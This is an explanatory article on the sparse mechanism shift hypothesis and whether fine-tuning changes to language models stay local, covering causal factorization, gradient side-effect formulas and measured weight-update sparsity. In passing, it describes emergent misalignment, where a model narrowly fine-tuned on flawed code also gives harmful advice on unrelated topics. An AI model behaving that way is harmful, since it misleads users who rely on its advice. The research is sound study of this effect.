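# Do fine-tuning updates stay local, as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis predicts?

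## The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis and what fine-tuning changes

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is the conjecture that when data differ slightly between two settings, the difference usually comes from changes in a few of the many separate processes that produce the data, while the rest stay the same. The idea belongs to causal modelling, the part of statistics and machine learning concerned with what causes what. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) stated it in the form that later work cites, in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*.

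Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that already works. A firm might train a general language model on a few thousand legal letters, hoping that it will write such letters better and otherwise stay the same. Schölkopf and colleagues gave a reason for this hope. They argued that if the parts of a model corresponded to causal mechanisms in the world, an agent facing a new task "may thus only need to adapt a few modules". The argument depends on that correspondence, and some narrow updates do spread widely. A striking example is emergent misalignment, where a model trained on narrowly flawed data also misbehaves on unrelated subjects.

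### Two ways to split the same data

Take n variables, X₁ to Xₙ, measured on one system. Their joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values. The rules of probability allow anyone to split it into a product of n conditional distributions, taking the variables in any order, and every such product returns the same joint distribution. One kind of split follows the causes. Draw an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly causes, and assume that the arrows form no loops and that no hidden common cause is at work. Then

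P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | PAᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ, meaning its direct causes. Each factor describes one mechanism, the process that sets a variable given its causes. Schölkopf and colleagues call this the causal or disentangled factorization, and they call products that ignore the arrows entangled.

The two kinds of product fit data from a single setting equally well, but they differ in how many factors must change when the setting does. The standard illustration, which Schölkopf and colleagues take from *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017), uses weather stations. Each station has an altitude A and an average annual temperature T, and altitude affects temperature. Austria and Switzerland have different spreads of altitude, so P(A) and the joint distribution differ between them. But the physics that makes high places cold is the same in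 both countries, so P(T | A) should be the same or nearly so. A model of one country built as P(A)P(T | A) can therefore reuse P(T | A) for the other, while a model built as P(T)P(A | T) has to change both factors.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose each station is either high or low and either cold or warm, and the two countries differ only in how many of their stations are high.

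| | Austria | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Stations that are high | 30% | 60% |
| High stations that are cold | 90% | 90% |
| Low stations that are cold | 20% | 20% |
| Stations that are cold | 41% | 62% |
| Cold stations that are high | 66% | 87% |
| Warm stations that are high | 5% | 16% |

The first three rows show the causal factorization, and only the first row changes. The last three rows show the reversed factorization of the same data, and all of them change. This follows from Bayes' rule, P(A | T) = P(T | A)P(A)/P(T), because the spread of altitudes affects both P(T) and P(A | T).

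Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) proved the general version for two variables in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*. If either causal mechanism changes, including the one that leads from cause to effect, both factors of the reversed product change, barring an exact cancellation. In *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of two cities with matching populations and different local taxes. They add that only parts of a causal model need adapting after a shift, whereas a non-causal model needs fine-tuning as a whole.

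The example depends on a convenient choice of countries. If Norway replaced Switzerland, P(T | A) would change too, because latitude also affects temperature and the model omits it. A mechanism carries over only if the model includes the causes that differ between the two settings.

### Independent mechanisms and sparse change

The example is based on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, according to which the process that generates a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) label the principle's two senses in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*.

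- **Influence:** changing one mechanism does not change the others. Moving every station 500 metres uphill would leave the law of cooling alone.
- **Information:** knowing one mechanism gives no clue to another. A list of Austrian altitudes contains no hint of how fast air cools with height.

Neither sense implies that the variables themselves are independent. Altitude and temperature correlate strongly, but P(A) and P(T | A) can still be independent of each other.

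Independence in the information sense needs a careful definition, because a mechanism is not a random quantity that could correlate with another. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) treats the principle as fundamentally informal, with several possible formalizations. One of them writes each mechanism as a string of bits and measures the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Two mechanisms count as independent if compressing them together saves no space over compressing them separately. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) explains that this usually fails in the backward direction, because the distribution of the effect and the reversed conditional both inherit properties from the same two original mechanisms. However, *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) notes that the reversed factors can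 also be independent when the relation is linear and the cause and noise are Gaussian.

Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesize that small distribution changes tend to show up in a sparse or local way in the causal factorization, and so should "usually not affect all factors simultaneously". They present this as a consequence of independent mechanisms, but it goes further. Independence in the influence sense means that changing one mechanism does not change the others. It leaves open how many mechanisms change at once. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) give a reason to expect few, which is that many changes come from the actions of agents, and an agent can seldom influence many underlying variables at a time. That seems right for someone closing an umbrella and less obviously right for a pandemic, although the hypothesis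 concerns small changes and a pandemic is a large one.

Perry and colleagues formalized the hypothesis as the weak assumption that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not. A shift that changed 99 of 100 mechanisms would satisfy it. They also point out that sparsity is not preserved when settings are pooled, because each pair may differ in only one or two mechanisms while every mechanism differs somewhere in the whole collection.

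The idea behind the hypothesis predates machine learning and has roots in economics. In a 1944 passage quoted in *The Emergence of Causal Calculus*, the economist Trygve Haavelmo described an economic model as standing for experiments that one could at least imagine arranging. He also assumed that changing one equation in such a model leaves the others intact. Herbert Simon's invariance criterion, which Schölkopf and colleagues name as an intellectual ancestor, defines the true causal order as the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention. Judea Pearl later made the autonomy of mechanisms central to causal inference. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) states the hypothesis in almost the same words used in 2021, but without the name.

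Applying the idea to networks requires two qualifications. The first is that sparsity depends on the choice of variables. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a finger that moves and makes a cube fall. Little changes in a description that uses the positions of the finger and cube, so the hypothesis applies to it. The hypothesis is false of a description that uses pixels, because many pixels change when the cube falls, and a shift in the camera or lighting may alter all of them at once.

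The other is that a system may not divide into separate mechanisms at all. The philosopher Cartwright (2001) argued this in *Modularity* with the example of a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves, which pushes the rack open and also breaks the circuit. Bolts hold the rack to the lever, so nothing acts on the rack alone. One could unbolt it, but in Cartwright's view the bolts explain why the toaster obeys the laws it does, and are not one more cause within the working toaster. Her main target is the doctrine that every effect has a cause of its own. This differs slightly from the claim that one law could be replaced while the others stay the same, though she sees no general reason to assume that either. The toaster doesn't refute the sparse shift hypothesis, which claims only to hold "usually". But it does show that separability needs to be checked for each system, and nobody designed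 a trained network to have separable parts.

### What fine-tuning does to a network

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training. A large language model has billions of weights, arranged in matrices, and they stay fixed while the model answers a question.

Training changes the weights by gradient steps. A loss function L measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples, and its gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. In its plainest form the step is

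θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights and η for a small step size. The rule has no built-in preference for changing few weights: every weight with a gradient other than zero moves. Bengio and colleagues showed that the expected gradient does vanish for unchanged mechanisms in a well-trained model with the right causal structure, but an ordinary language model comes with no such structure.

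Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with desired responses, making those responses more likely. They may be quite unlike anything the model would have written. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the model typically writes its own responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because these responses are close to what the model already does, they tend to require finer adjustments. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this closeness as the reason reinforcement learning often changes fewer weights than supervised training on human-written text.

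LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can do either while training far fewer numbers. It leaves each chosen weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. But BA generally has no zeros, so W + BA differs from W in every entry, and the change is not sparse even though few numbers were trained. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, accordingly separates methods that add modules from sparse fine-tuning, which trains only a selected subset of the model's own weights.

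Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result back, so a change in an early layer can alter the input to every layer above it.

Researchers who study the inside of models look for features and circuits. A feature is a property that the model represents, often as a direction in the residual stream. For example, a feature might represent that the text is in French or that the speaker is angry. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. To find a circuit, researchers switch components off, or swap in their values from another input, and check whether the behaviour persists.

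In a network, "mechanism" means a circuit with one identifiable job, which is the nearest thing a network has to a causal mechanism. This is only an analogy, because P(T | A) is a fact about the Alps, while a circuit reflects how one training run happened to arrange the arithmetic. For example, a model that stored the bottom three rows of the weather station table would predict Austrian data exactly as well as one that stored the top three, so a loss measured only on Austrian data could not distinguish them.

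### What a local update would be

The hypothesis is about the processes that generate data, so it leaves open what it means for a network's update to be local. People may use "local" to mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Locality in weights means that few weights changed, or that the changes are confined to a few layers. It is the easiest kind to check because it requires only the two versions of the model and a threshold for ignoring small changes. It is also the furthest from what most people want to know, for much the same reason that counting the pixels that change is a poor way to describe a falling cube.

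A fine-tuning update is local in mechanisms if it changes what only a few circuits or features do. Checking this requires finding the mechanisms first, and a small weight change doesn't prove that the relevant mechanism changed. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tests this directly in models adapted to languages with little training data. Updating only the weights in the circuit that the researchers had located worked well, but updating an equally restricted set of weights outside it sometimes worked well too. This suggests that training can use spare capacity elsewhere instead of editing the existing mechanism.

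*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model whose internal representations kept their structure in the early layers and diverged from the original model's in the last three. The pattern was nearly identical across three random seeds (a correlation of 0.99). Patching at a single layer was enough to reproduce the behavioural shift in the original model, lowering its score on that behaviour by 18.3 points. These results are good evidence of where the shift is located, but they do not establish how many mechanisms those layers contain or what else the model now does differently.

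Locality in behaviour means that the model responds as before to inputs the update was not meant to affect. Any change in those responses is a side effect. The firm with the legal letters cares about this kind of locality, which is the hardest to establish because nobody can test every input.

Changing a single mechanism can still have widespread effects on a model's behavior. For example, if an update altered only the mechanism that sets the tone of every reply, every reply would change. The same happens in the causal example of Austria and Switzerland, where only the distribution of altitudes differs, but temperatures differ too because they depend on altitude.

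## Deriving a testable prediction about updates

Bengio and colleagues' zero-gradient result is a small version of the claim that a sparse shift should produce a local update. It does not apply directly to an ordinary language model, but each step of its proof depends on a condition we can look for in a network.

### The zero-gradient result

The simplest setting has two variables, a cause A and an effect B, each with N possible values. One model follows the causal order and stores tables for P(A) and P(B | A). The other stores P(B) and P(A | B). Every table has its own parameters. Both models train on one distribution until they fit it equally well. Then P(A) changes while P(B | A) stays the same, and both models continue training on the new data.

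Proposition 1 concerns the average gradient in this second round of training. A module's expected gradient is zero if

- the module matched its true conditional distribution after the first round,
- its inputs are the true causal parents of its variable, and
- that conditional distribution did not change.

The proof is short. The log-likelihood of an example V is a sum with one term per module,

log P(V) = Σᵢ log P_θᵢ(Vᵢ | PAᵢ),

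and the parameters θᵢ appear only in term i, so the other modules drop out of the gradient for θᵢ. To average over the new data, fix the values of the parents and then average over Vᵢ. The mechanism that sets Vᵢ is the old one, and the module already matches it, so the average uses the module's own probabilities:

Σᵥ P_θ(v | pa) · ∂/∂θ log P_θ(v | pa) = ∂/∂θ Σᵥ P_θ(v | pa) = ∂/∂θ (1) = 0.

The first equality holds because p times the derivative of log p is the derivative of p. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0. This is true for each setting of the parents separately, so the parents' distribution can shift in any way without affecting the result. The argument fails with the wrong parents, because P(A | B) changes when P(A) does.

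The gradient for an unchanged module is zero only on average. A single example can still produce a nonzero gradient, so unchanged modules drift a little at random when the batches are small.

Bengio and colleagues then counted the parameters each model would have to relearn. A table for P(A) has N − 1 free parameters, because the last probability follows from the others. A table for P(B | A) has N such rows, so it has N(N − 1) free parameters. When only P(A) changes, the causal model has to relearn N − 1 parameters, while the reversed model has to relearn all N² − 1. For N = 10, that is 9 versus 99. They inferred that the causal model should need far fewer examples. If P(B | A) had changed instead, the counts would have been 90 and 99, giving the causal model little advantage.

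Their experiment used N = 10 and 10,000 runs. Every run changed the distribution of the cause, P(A), with 100 random changes for each of 100 starting distributions. The causal model adapted faster. The gap was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and with more data the two models reached the same log-likelihood.

### Speed of adaptation and place of adaptation

The counting argument has a gap, as Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues pointed out in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2021). Guarantees on how fast stochastic gradient descent converges do not typically depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on how far the parameters have to travel, measured by

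δ = ‖θ_start − θ_target‖².

For a change to the cause, this distance supports the original finding. If each variable has K values, δ is at least K times as large for the reversed model as for the causal one.

A change to the effect can reverse the result. Suppose someone replaced every thermometer in the weather stations with a device that prints random numbers. Temperature readings would no longer depend on altitude. This shift is sparse, because only P(T | A) changes in the causal factorization. But when Le Priol and colleagues simulated shifts of this kind, with K = 20 and starting distributions drawn as in the 2019 experiment, the reversed model started closer to its target and adapted faster than the causal model.

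This happens in the extreme case where cause and effect were independent to begin with. The reversed model's table for the cause given the effect then stays correct, so only the K numbers for the effect's own distribution need to change. The causal model stores that distribution K times, once for each value of the cause, and all K copies need to change. With K = 20, that is 400 numbers in the causal model, compared with 20 in the reversed model.

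Whether the causal model adapts faster depends on the starting distribution and on what changes. When Le Priol and colleagues averaged results over five changes to the cause and five to the effect, the causal model was still faster overall. That advantage disappeared when they drew starting distributions that put most of the probability on a few values. When they changed a single row of the probability table for the effect given the cause, the causal model had at most a slight advantage, although a parameter count predicts a large one. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a third, sensitive variable, such as a protected characteristic, to both models. If only that variable's own distribution changes, the two models adapt equally fast.

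So the causally correct model does not always adapt fastest. Proposition 1 still holds, however. In the thermometer example, the module for P(A) still has an expected gradient of zero, and the whole update falls on P(T | A), as it should. The update is local to one mechanism, but it is also slow. Quick learning during fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the update was local.

Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, measured which parts of a model receive updates. They generated synthetic data from causal graphs with 10 or 20 variables and gave each variable a small neural network that predicts it from others. Each network received only its variable's causal parents as input in the causal models, and all the other variables in the models they call monolithic. Then they intervened on one variable, trained every network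 on the new data, and recorded the size of each network's gradient.

In the monolithic models, adaptation greatly changed most of the networks, including those whose mechanisms had stayed the same. In the causal models, it mostly changed the network for the altered variable. With enough data for both training and adaptation, letting all the networks change produced nearly the same update as training only that one.

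This is the clearest support for the prediction from any trained neural network described so far. The monolithic models also had a separate network for every variable, so separate weights were not enough to keep the update local, and the difference came from the networks' inputs. A network that has learned to predict a cause from its effect must relearn when something else starts to control the effect. But Scherrer and colleagues used data in which the causal variables were given, the graph had no loops and there were no hidden common causes, and none of these conditions holds for language.

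### What a language model lacks

The proof requires each module's parameters to appear in only one term of the likelihood, but a transformer uses the same weights to predict every token of every text. Even if it contains a circuit for one task, it may also use that circuit's weights for other tasks.

The prediction also requires each variable to be conditioned on its causal parents. A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and the order of a text is often not the order of causes. A medical report may list a fever and a cough before it names influenza. A model trained on such reports learns the probability of the disease given the symptoms, which changes with every flu season, although the way influenza produces a fever does not. The tokens are also not the causal variables. Bengio and colleagues tested a model that was given mixtures of the true cause and effect instead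 of the variables themselves. When the mixture was even (a rotation by 45 degrees), the causal direction no longer had any advantage.

A model could in principle recover the hidden variables from data, but a fine-tuning set usually provides too little information. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) proved that a learner can recover hidden factors, up to their order and a rescaling of each, if it favours sparse dependencies among them. The learner must know which setting or action each observation came from, though not which factor each intervention changed. The map from factors to observations must be smooth and reversible, the factors' distribution must vary in enough different ways between settings, and the pattern of dependencies must meet a further condition. A typical fine-tuning run supplies one new setting,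 with no record of what changed from the original training data, and a single comparison is not enough to separate hundreds of factors.

Yet one part of Proposition 1 applies to any language model, even one without modules. If the training responses are sampled from the model's own distribution, the average gradient is zero for every weight, by the same identity that ends the proof. If the firm from the introduction fine-tuned only on legal prompts, with the model's own unfiltered samples as responses, the expected first step would therefore be zero. The weights move because the training responses differ from what the model would have written, not simply because the topic is narrow. When the responses do differ, the proof does not imply that the gradient will stay within a few mechanisms.

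### The effect of one step on another input

What a gradient step does elsewhere can be worked out directly. Let f(x) be one number that the model computes for input x, such as its score for a particular next token. Training on x changes the weights by Δθ = −η∇L(x), where L(x) is the loss on that example. If the step is small, the output for a different input x′ changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights:

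Δf(x′) ≈ ∇f(x′) · Δθ = −η ∇f(x′) · ∇L(x).

The loss depends on the weights only through the output, so by the chain rule ∇L(x) = g(x)∇f(x), where g(x) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. This gives

Δf(x′) ≈ −η · g(x) · [∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)].

The side effect is the product of the step size, the error on the training example and the inner product of the two outputs' gradients. The inner product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results, so a weight contributes only if both outputs are sensitive to it.

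A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, so the numbers become matrices, but the structure is the same. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used such a decomposition to study how training on one response changes the probability of others. Their proposed explanations include one for a type of hallucination in which a fine-tuned model answers question A with phrases or facts from the training response to question B. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the parts similarity (the inner products), prediction gap (the error) and normalization (the conversion of changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests. It considers only the first token of the response, partly because that token largely determines whether the model refuses.

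Replacing the output with the loss gives a version that shows whether the side effect helps or harms:

ΔL(x′) ≈ −η ∇L(x′) · ∇L(x).

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases et al., 2018) defines transfer and interference by the sign of this inner product. Transfer occurs when it is positive, so that training on x also lowers the loss on x′, and interference occurs when it is negative, so that training on x raises that loss. The inner product is symmetric, so a step on x′ would have the same first-order effect on the loss on x.

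Two inputs that use entirely separate weights have an inner product of zero. This is how separate modules in the causal models avoid interfering with one another. Riemer and colleagues point out that without shared weights there is also no transfer. A firm that taught such a model to write clearer legal letters could not expect the training to make its contracts clearer too. Inputs that share weights can still have an inner product of zero if the positive and negative contributions cancel.

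The formula describes one small step, but fine-tuning may take thousands, and each step changes the gradients on which the next one depends. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), which derives the same formula, Ren and Sutherland checked that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. But in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) predicted that influence can peak sharply or change sign when a network passes from one stage of learning to the next, and confirmed this in a toy model. Both findings may hold, since a short fine-tuning run may stay within a single stage, but they suggest that the formula is more reliable for a short run than for a long one. The formula also changes under Adam, a common optimizer for fine-tuning, which rescales the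 gradient of each weight and so replaces the plain inner product with a weighted one.

### A network with three weights

A model with three weights is enough to show that the number of weights an update changes is only loosely related to how far its effects spread. Let the output be f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, where a coding question has features (1, 0, 1) and a medical question has features (0, 1, 1). Only the coding output uses w₁, only the medical output uses w₂, and both use w₃. The task is to raise the coding output by exactly 1, and any change to the medical output is a side effect.

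| Update | Change in (w₁, w₂, w₃) | Weights changed | Change for code | Change for medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private weight only | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Shared weight only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Smallest total change | (½, 0, ½) | 2 | +1 | +½ |
| Smallest change that spares medicine | (⅔, −⅓, ⅓) | 3 | +1 | 0 |

The first two updates are equally sparse, but one is fully local in behaviour and the other is fully broad. The last update has no side effect, because its changes to w₂ and w₃ cancel for medicine. It would still rank as the least local of the four by number of changed weights, because it changes every weight in the model.

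Gradient descent produces the third update. The gradient of a linear output is its input, so each step on the coding question moves the weights along (1, 0, 1), splitting the change evenly between the private weight and the shared one. This is the update with minimum norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared changes. By the inner-product formula, the medical output changes half as much as the coding output, because the inner product of code with medicine is 1 and that of code with itself is 2. The coding data don't favour the private weight, since all four updates fit those data perfectly. A preference for one of them has to come from the training method or from data about medicine.

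The shared part is harder to see in real networks because they have layers. Suppose that f(x) = v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with code as (1, 0) and medicine as (0, 1). The two inputs have no feature in common, but both outputs pass through v, so the inner product of their gradients is w₁w₂. Unless one of those weights is zero, training on code changes the output for medicine. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) makes the same point about useful generalization, showing that shared weights can carry what a network learned about features in the training data over to features absent from it. Two topics can therefore look unrelated and still have overlapping gradients, so that training on one has side effects on the other.

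*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides some evidence of this pattern in language models. It compares models before and after narrow fine-tuning on flawed data. Where the activations for training prompts and evaluation prompts occupied more similar subspaces, fine-tuning tended to shift the two sets of activations in more similar directions, as expected from the three-weight model. This is a correlation between activations, but the formula is about gradients, so the result supports the general idea without testing the formula.

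### What would count for or against the prediction

If the fine-tuning data differ from the model's existing behaviour in only a few mechanisms, and the model has parts that correspond to those mechanisms, training should change the function of only a few parts. Behaviour should then change only on inputs for which the model uses those parts. This prediction can fail at three levels, and the evidence is stronger at some levels than at others.

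| Level | Counts for | Counts against | Settles little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Narrow data change fewer weights than broad data do under the same training, and those weights alone reproduce the new behaviour | Narrow and broad data change equally many weights, and no small subset reproduces the new behaviour | A low or high count from one run |
| Mechanisms | A few circuits or features change their function, and restoring them removes the new behaviour | Many unrelated circuits or features must be restored before the new behaviour goes away | Changed weights inside a circuit that still works as before |
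| Behaviour | Responses change only on inputs that use the altered mechanism | Responses change on inputs that do not use it | Broad change with no known mechanism behind it |

Results about weights are the weakest evidence, as the three-weight example shows, but a control makes them more useful. Suppose that fine-tuning on legal letters changes 5 per cent of a model's weights. If fine-tuning on a random mix of subjects, with the same method and number of steps, also changes 5 per cent, the sparsity probably comes from the method rather than from the letters' narrow subject matter. The researcher should decide beforehand how small a change counts as zero and use the same threshold in both runs.

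Tests on mechanisms match Proposition 1 most closely. A good test should check both that restoring the few changed parts to their original versions removes the new behaviour and that copying the changed parts into the original model produces it. It should also check that the other circuits still work. If the new behaviour depends on spare capacity instead of an existing circuit, the update may still be local in mechanisms, but the model has added a part, whereas the hypothesis predicts that an old one is revised.

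Narrow behavioural change fits the prediction well, provided that the tests go far enough from the training topic to detect broader changes. Broad change counts against the hypothesis if training altered many mechanisms, but not if it altered one that many responses depend on, such as whatever determines the kind of speaker the model portrays.

This ambiguity could make the hypothesis impossible to refute, because its defenders could attribute any broad change to a shared mechanism that nobody has found. To avoid this, a researcher should name the suspected mechanism before testing, and the inputs it should and should not affect. The explanation fails if responses change on inputs the mechanism should not affect, or if restoring the mechanism to its state before fine-tuning leaves most of the broad change in place.

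The data need the same scrutiny, because a dataset on a narrow topic is not necessarily a narrow shift. For example, programming answers with security holes might come from a programmer who knows little about security or from one who wants to do harm. Ignorance of security would mainly affect code, whereas a wish to do harm would also affect medical advice. If the model learns the second explanation, the firm that trained it would consider bad medical advice a side effect, but a change in that one mechanism should produce it.

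## Measuring how many weights change

A measurement of locality in weights compares two checkpoints (saved copies of the model), one from before fine-tuning and one from after. If θ⁰ and θ¹ are the old and new values of n weights, the share that changed is

(number of weights with |θ¹ᵢ − θ⁰ᵢ| > ε) / n,

where ε is the tolerance for small changes. Researchers usually report the remaining share as the sparsity of the update. In practice the count depends heavily on the method. For one published model, DeepScaleR, estimates of the share that changed range from 6 to 46 per cent.

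### The tolerance and the number format

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning, counting a weight as changed only if it differed by more than 0.00001. Only about 5 to 30 per cent of the weights had changed, and this held for seven training algorithms and several model families. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 14 per cent of the weights changed over more than 8,000 training steps. The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every matrix, and only the normalization layers stayed almost untouched. Supervised fine-tuning, by comparison, changed 85 to 94 per cent of the weights.

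In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) counted changed weights at several tolerances. They mainly studied on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own responses and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. The three models below all started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, and the one trained with reinforcement learning is DeepScaleR.

| Training | Any change | More than 0.00001 | More than 0.0001 |
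|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on a teacher's responses | 73% | 73% | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning | 23% | 22% | 6% |
| On-policy distillation | 18% | 17% | 2% |

The methods keep the same order at every tolerance, but the share for reinforcement learning falls by three quarters. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used an even larger tolerance, 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the original weights in the same matrix. If that standard deviation is 0.02, a weight has to move by 0.0002 to count, 20 times as far as Mukherjee and colleagues required. No weight exceeded this tolerance in either of two reinforcement learning runs, one that trained all of a 14-billion-weight model and one that trained a LoRA adapter on a 32-billion-weight model. Verma concludes that the update consists of tiny, spread-out shifts, with no distinct subnetwork.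 Two runs are not many, but the result fits the trend in the table.

The number format also affects the count. Many models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between values grow with the size of the weight. Neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart near 0.02, but only 0.000008 apart near 0.0015. With a tolerance of 0.00001, the smallest possible change counts for the larger weight but not for the smaller one. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a relative tolerance of 0.1 per cent, which is smaller than the gaps, so any change in a stored value counts. By this measure, reinforcement learning changed 8 to 64 per cent of the weights and supervised fine-tuning changed 81 to 99 per cent.

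They found that 46 per cent of DeepScaleR's weights changed, twice the figure of Yu and colleagues, and neither paper explains the gap. Rounding may be the reason. DeepScaleR's published weights are 32-bit numbers, and Yu and colleagues rounded them to BF16 before comparing. A comparison without that rounding would pick up many more small changes.

### Why most weights seem to stay the same

A weight that ends training with the same BF16 value may still have received updates. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured the gradients and stored weights of five models as they learned to solve maths problems. At each step, about 99 per cent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99 per cent kept the same BF16 value.

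The standard training set-up explains how both can be true. It keeps a precise 32-bit copy of every weight, applies each update to that copy, and rounds the result to BF16 whenever the model processes text. Most updates are too small to change the rounded value. The optimizer, Adam, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so the step is usually close to the learning rate however large or small the gradient is. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning. A change registers in BF16 only when it reaches roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02,

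0.02 / 256 ≈ 0.00008, and 0.00008 / 0.000003 ≈ 26.

The weight has to move about 26 steps in the same direction before the model computes with a different number. (The 1/256 rule is approximate, and the exact BF16 spacing gives about 20 steps for a weight that starts in the middle of its rounding interval.) If each step went up or down at random, this would take about 26², or nearly 700, steps on average, but the training runs lasted 400 steps.

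Comparing consecutive steps finds far fewer changed weights than comparing the first and last checkpoints, because small updates add up over a run. Both measurements are valid, but neither shows that the weights that appear unchanged received no updates. Mukherjee and colleagues inferred from one run that about 70 per cent of the weights stayed untouched throughout training, but Miahi and Belilovsky found dense gradients, which make this unlikely. Most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, and they cite a separate experiment in which 32-bit storage also removed most of it.

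This makes the number of changed weights a weaker test of the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. Narrow data might produce small gradients for most weights, but Adam would largely even out the sizes of the updates. The number of changed weights then depends mainly on the learning rate, the number of steps, the sizes of the weights and how consistently each weight's gradient keeps the same sign. Of these, only the consistency of the gradients has much to do with what the model is learning.

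The learning rate also complicates the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, supervised training used a learning rate ten times that of on-policy distillation and went through its data three times instead of once. The weight of 0.02 registers a change after 8 steps in one direction at the higher rate, compared with 78 at the lower rate. Some of the gap in the table probably comes from these settings.

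Mukherjee and colleagues favour another explanation, that fewer weights change when the training responses are familiar to the model. Supervised training on correct answers sampled from the model itself changed only 9 per cent of the weights in one case. Training on pairs of better and worse responses, which normally changes few weights, changed about 93 per cent when the responses were unfamiliar. This fits the earlier result that a model's own unfiltered samples give an average gradient of zero. When responses are close to the model's own, more of each gradient is noise, so successive steps tend to cancel and fewer weights pass the rounding threshold. The two explanations are compatible. Some of these comparisons rely on published checkpoints, whose training settings may also differ.

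### Which weights reinforcement learning moves

Reinforcement learning changes some weights more readily than others. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that started from the same checkpoint and were trained with different data and reinforcement learning algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in at least one. In a middle layer, this share averaged 55 to 60 per cent, depending on the matrix, against 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. The changes formed bands along certain rows and columns. They tended to fall on weights close to zero and to miss the "principal" weights, which are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the matrix. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in on-policy distillation, where the smallest tenth of the weights in a typical matrix accounted for 37 per cent of the changes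 and the principal tenth for 5 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning keeps each step close to the model's current behaviour, and that the structure of the trained matrices steers the step in directions that disturb the model little. They argue that BF16 only makes this bias more visible. To test the role of structure, they scrambled two layers of a model without changing its outputs, then trained it. In those two layers, the weights that changed overlapped with those from an ordinary run only about as much as expected by chance, while in the other layers the overlap stayed high.

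The experiment shows that the starting weights determine where the changes appear, but not whether this is due to the matrix's structure or to rounding. Scrambling a matrix also changes which entries are small, and small weights are the first to cross a rounding threshold.

The training data seem to matter less to which weights change. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 1.6 times as many changed weights as chance would predict, while two runs trained on different data, one on general preference data and the other on maths, shared about 1.8 times as many. If the location of the changes depended on the subject of the training, different data should have reduced the overlap. The location seems to depend more on the starting model than on what it learned.

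### Training only the selected weights

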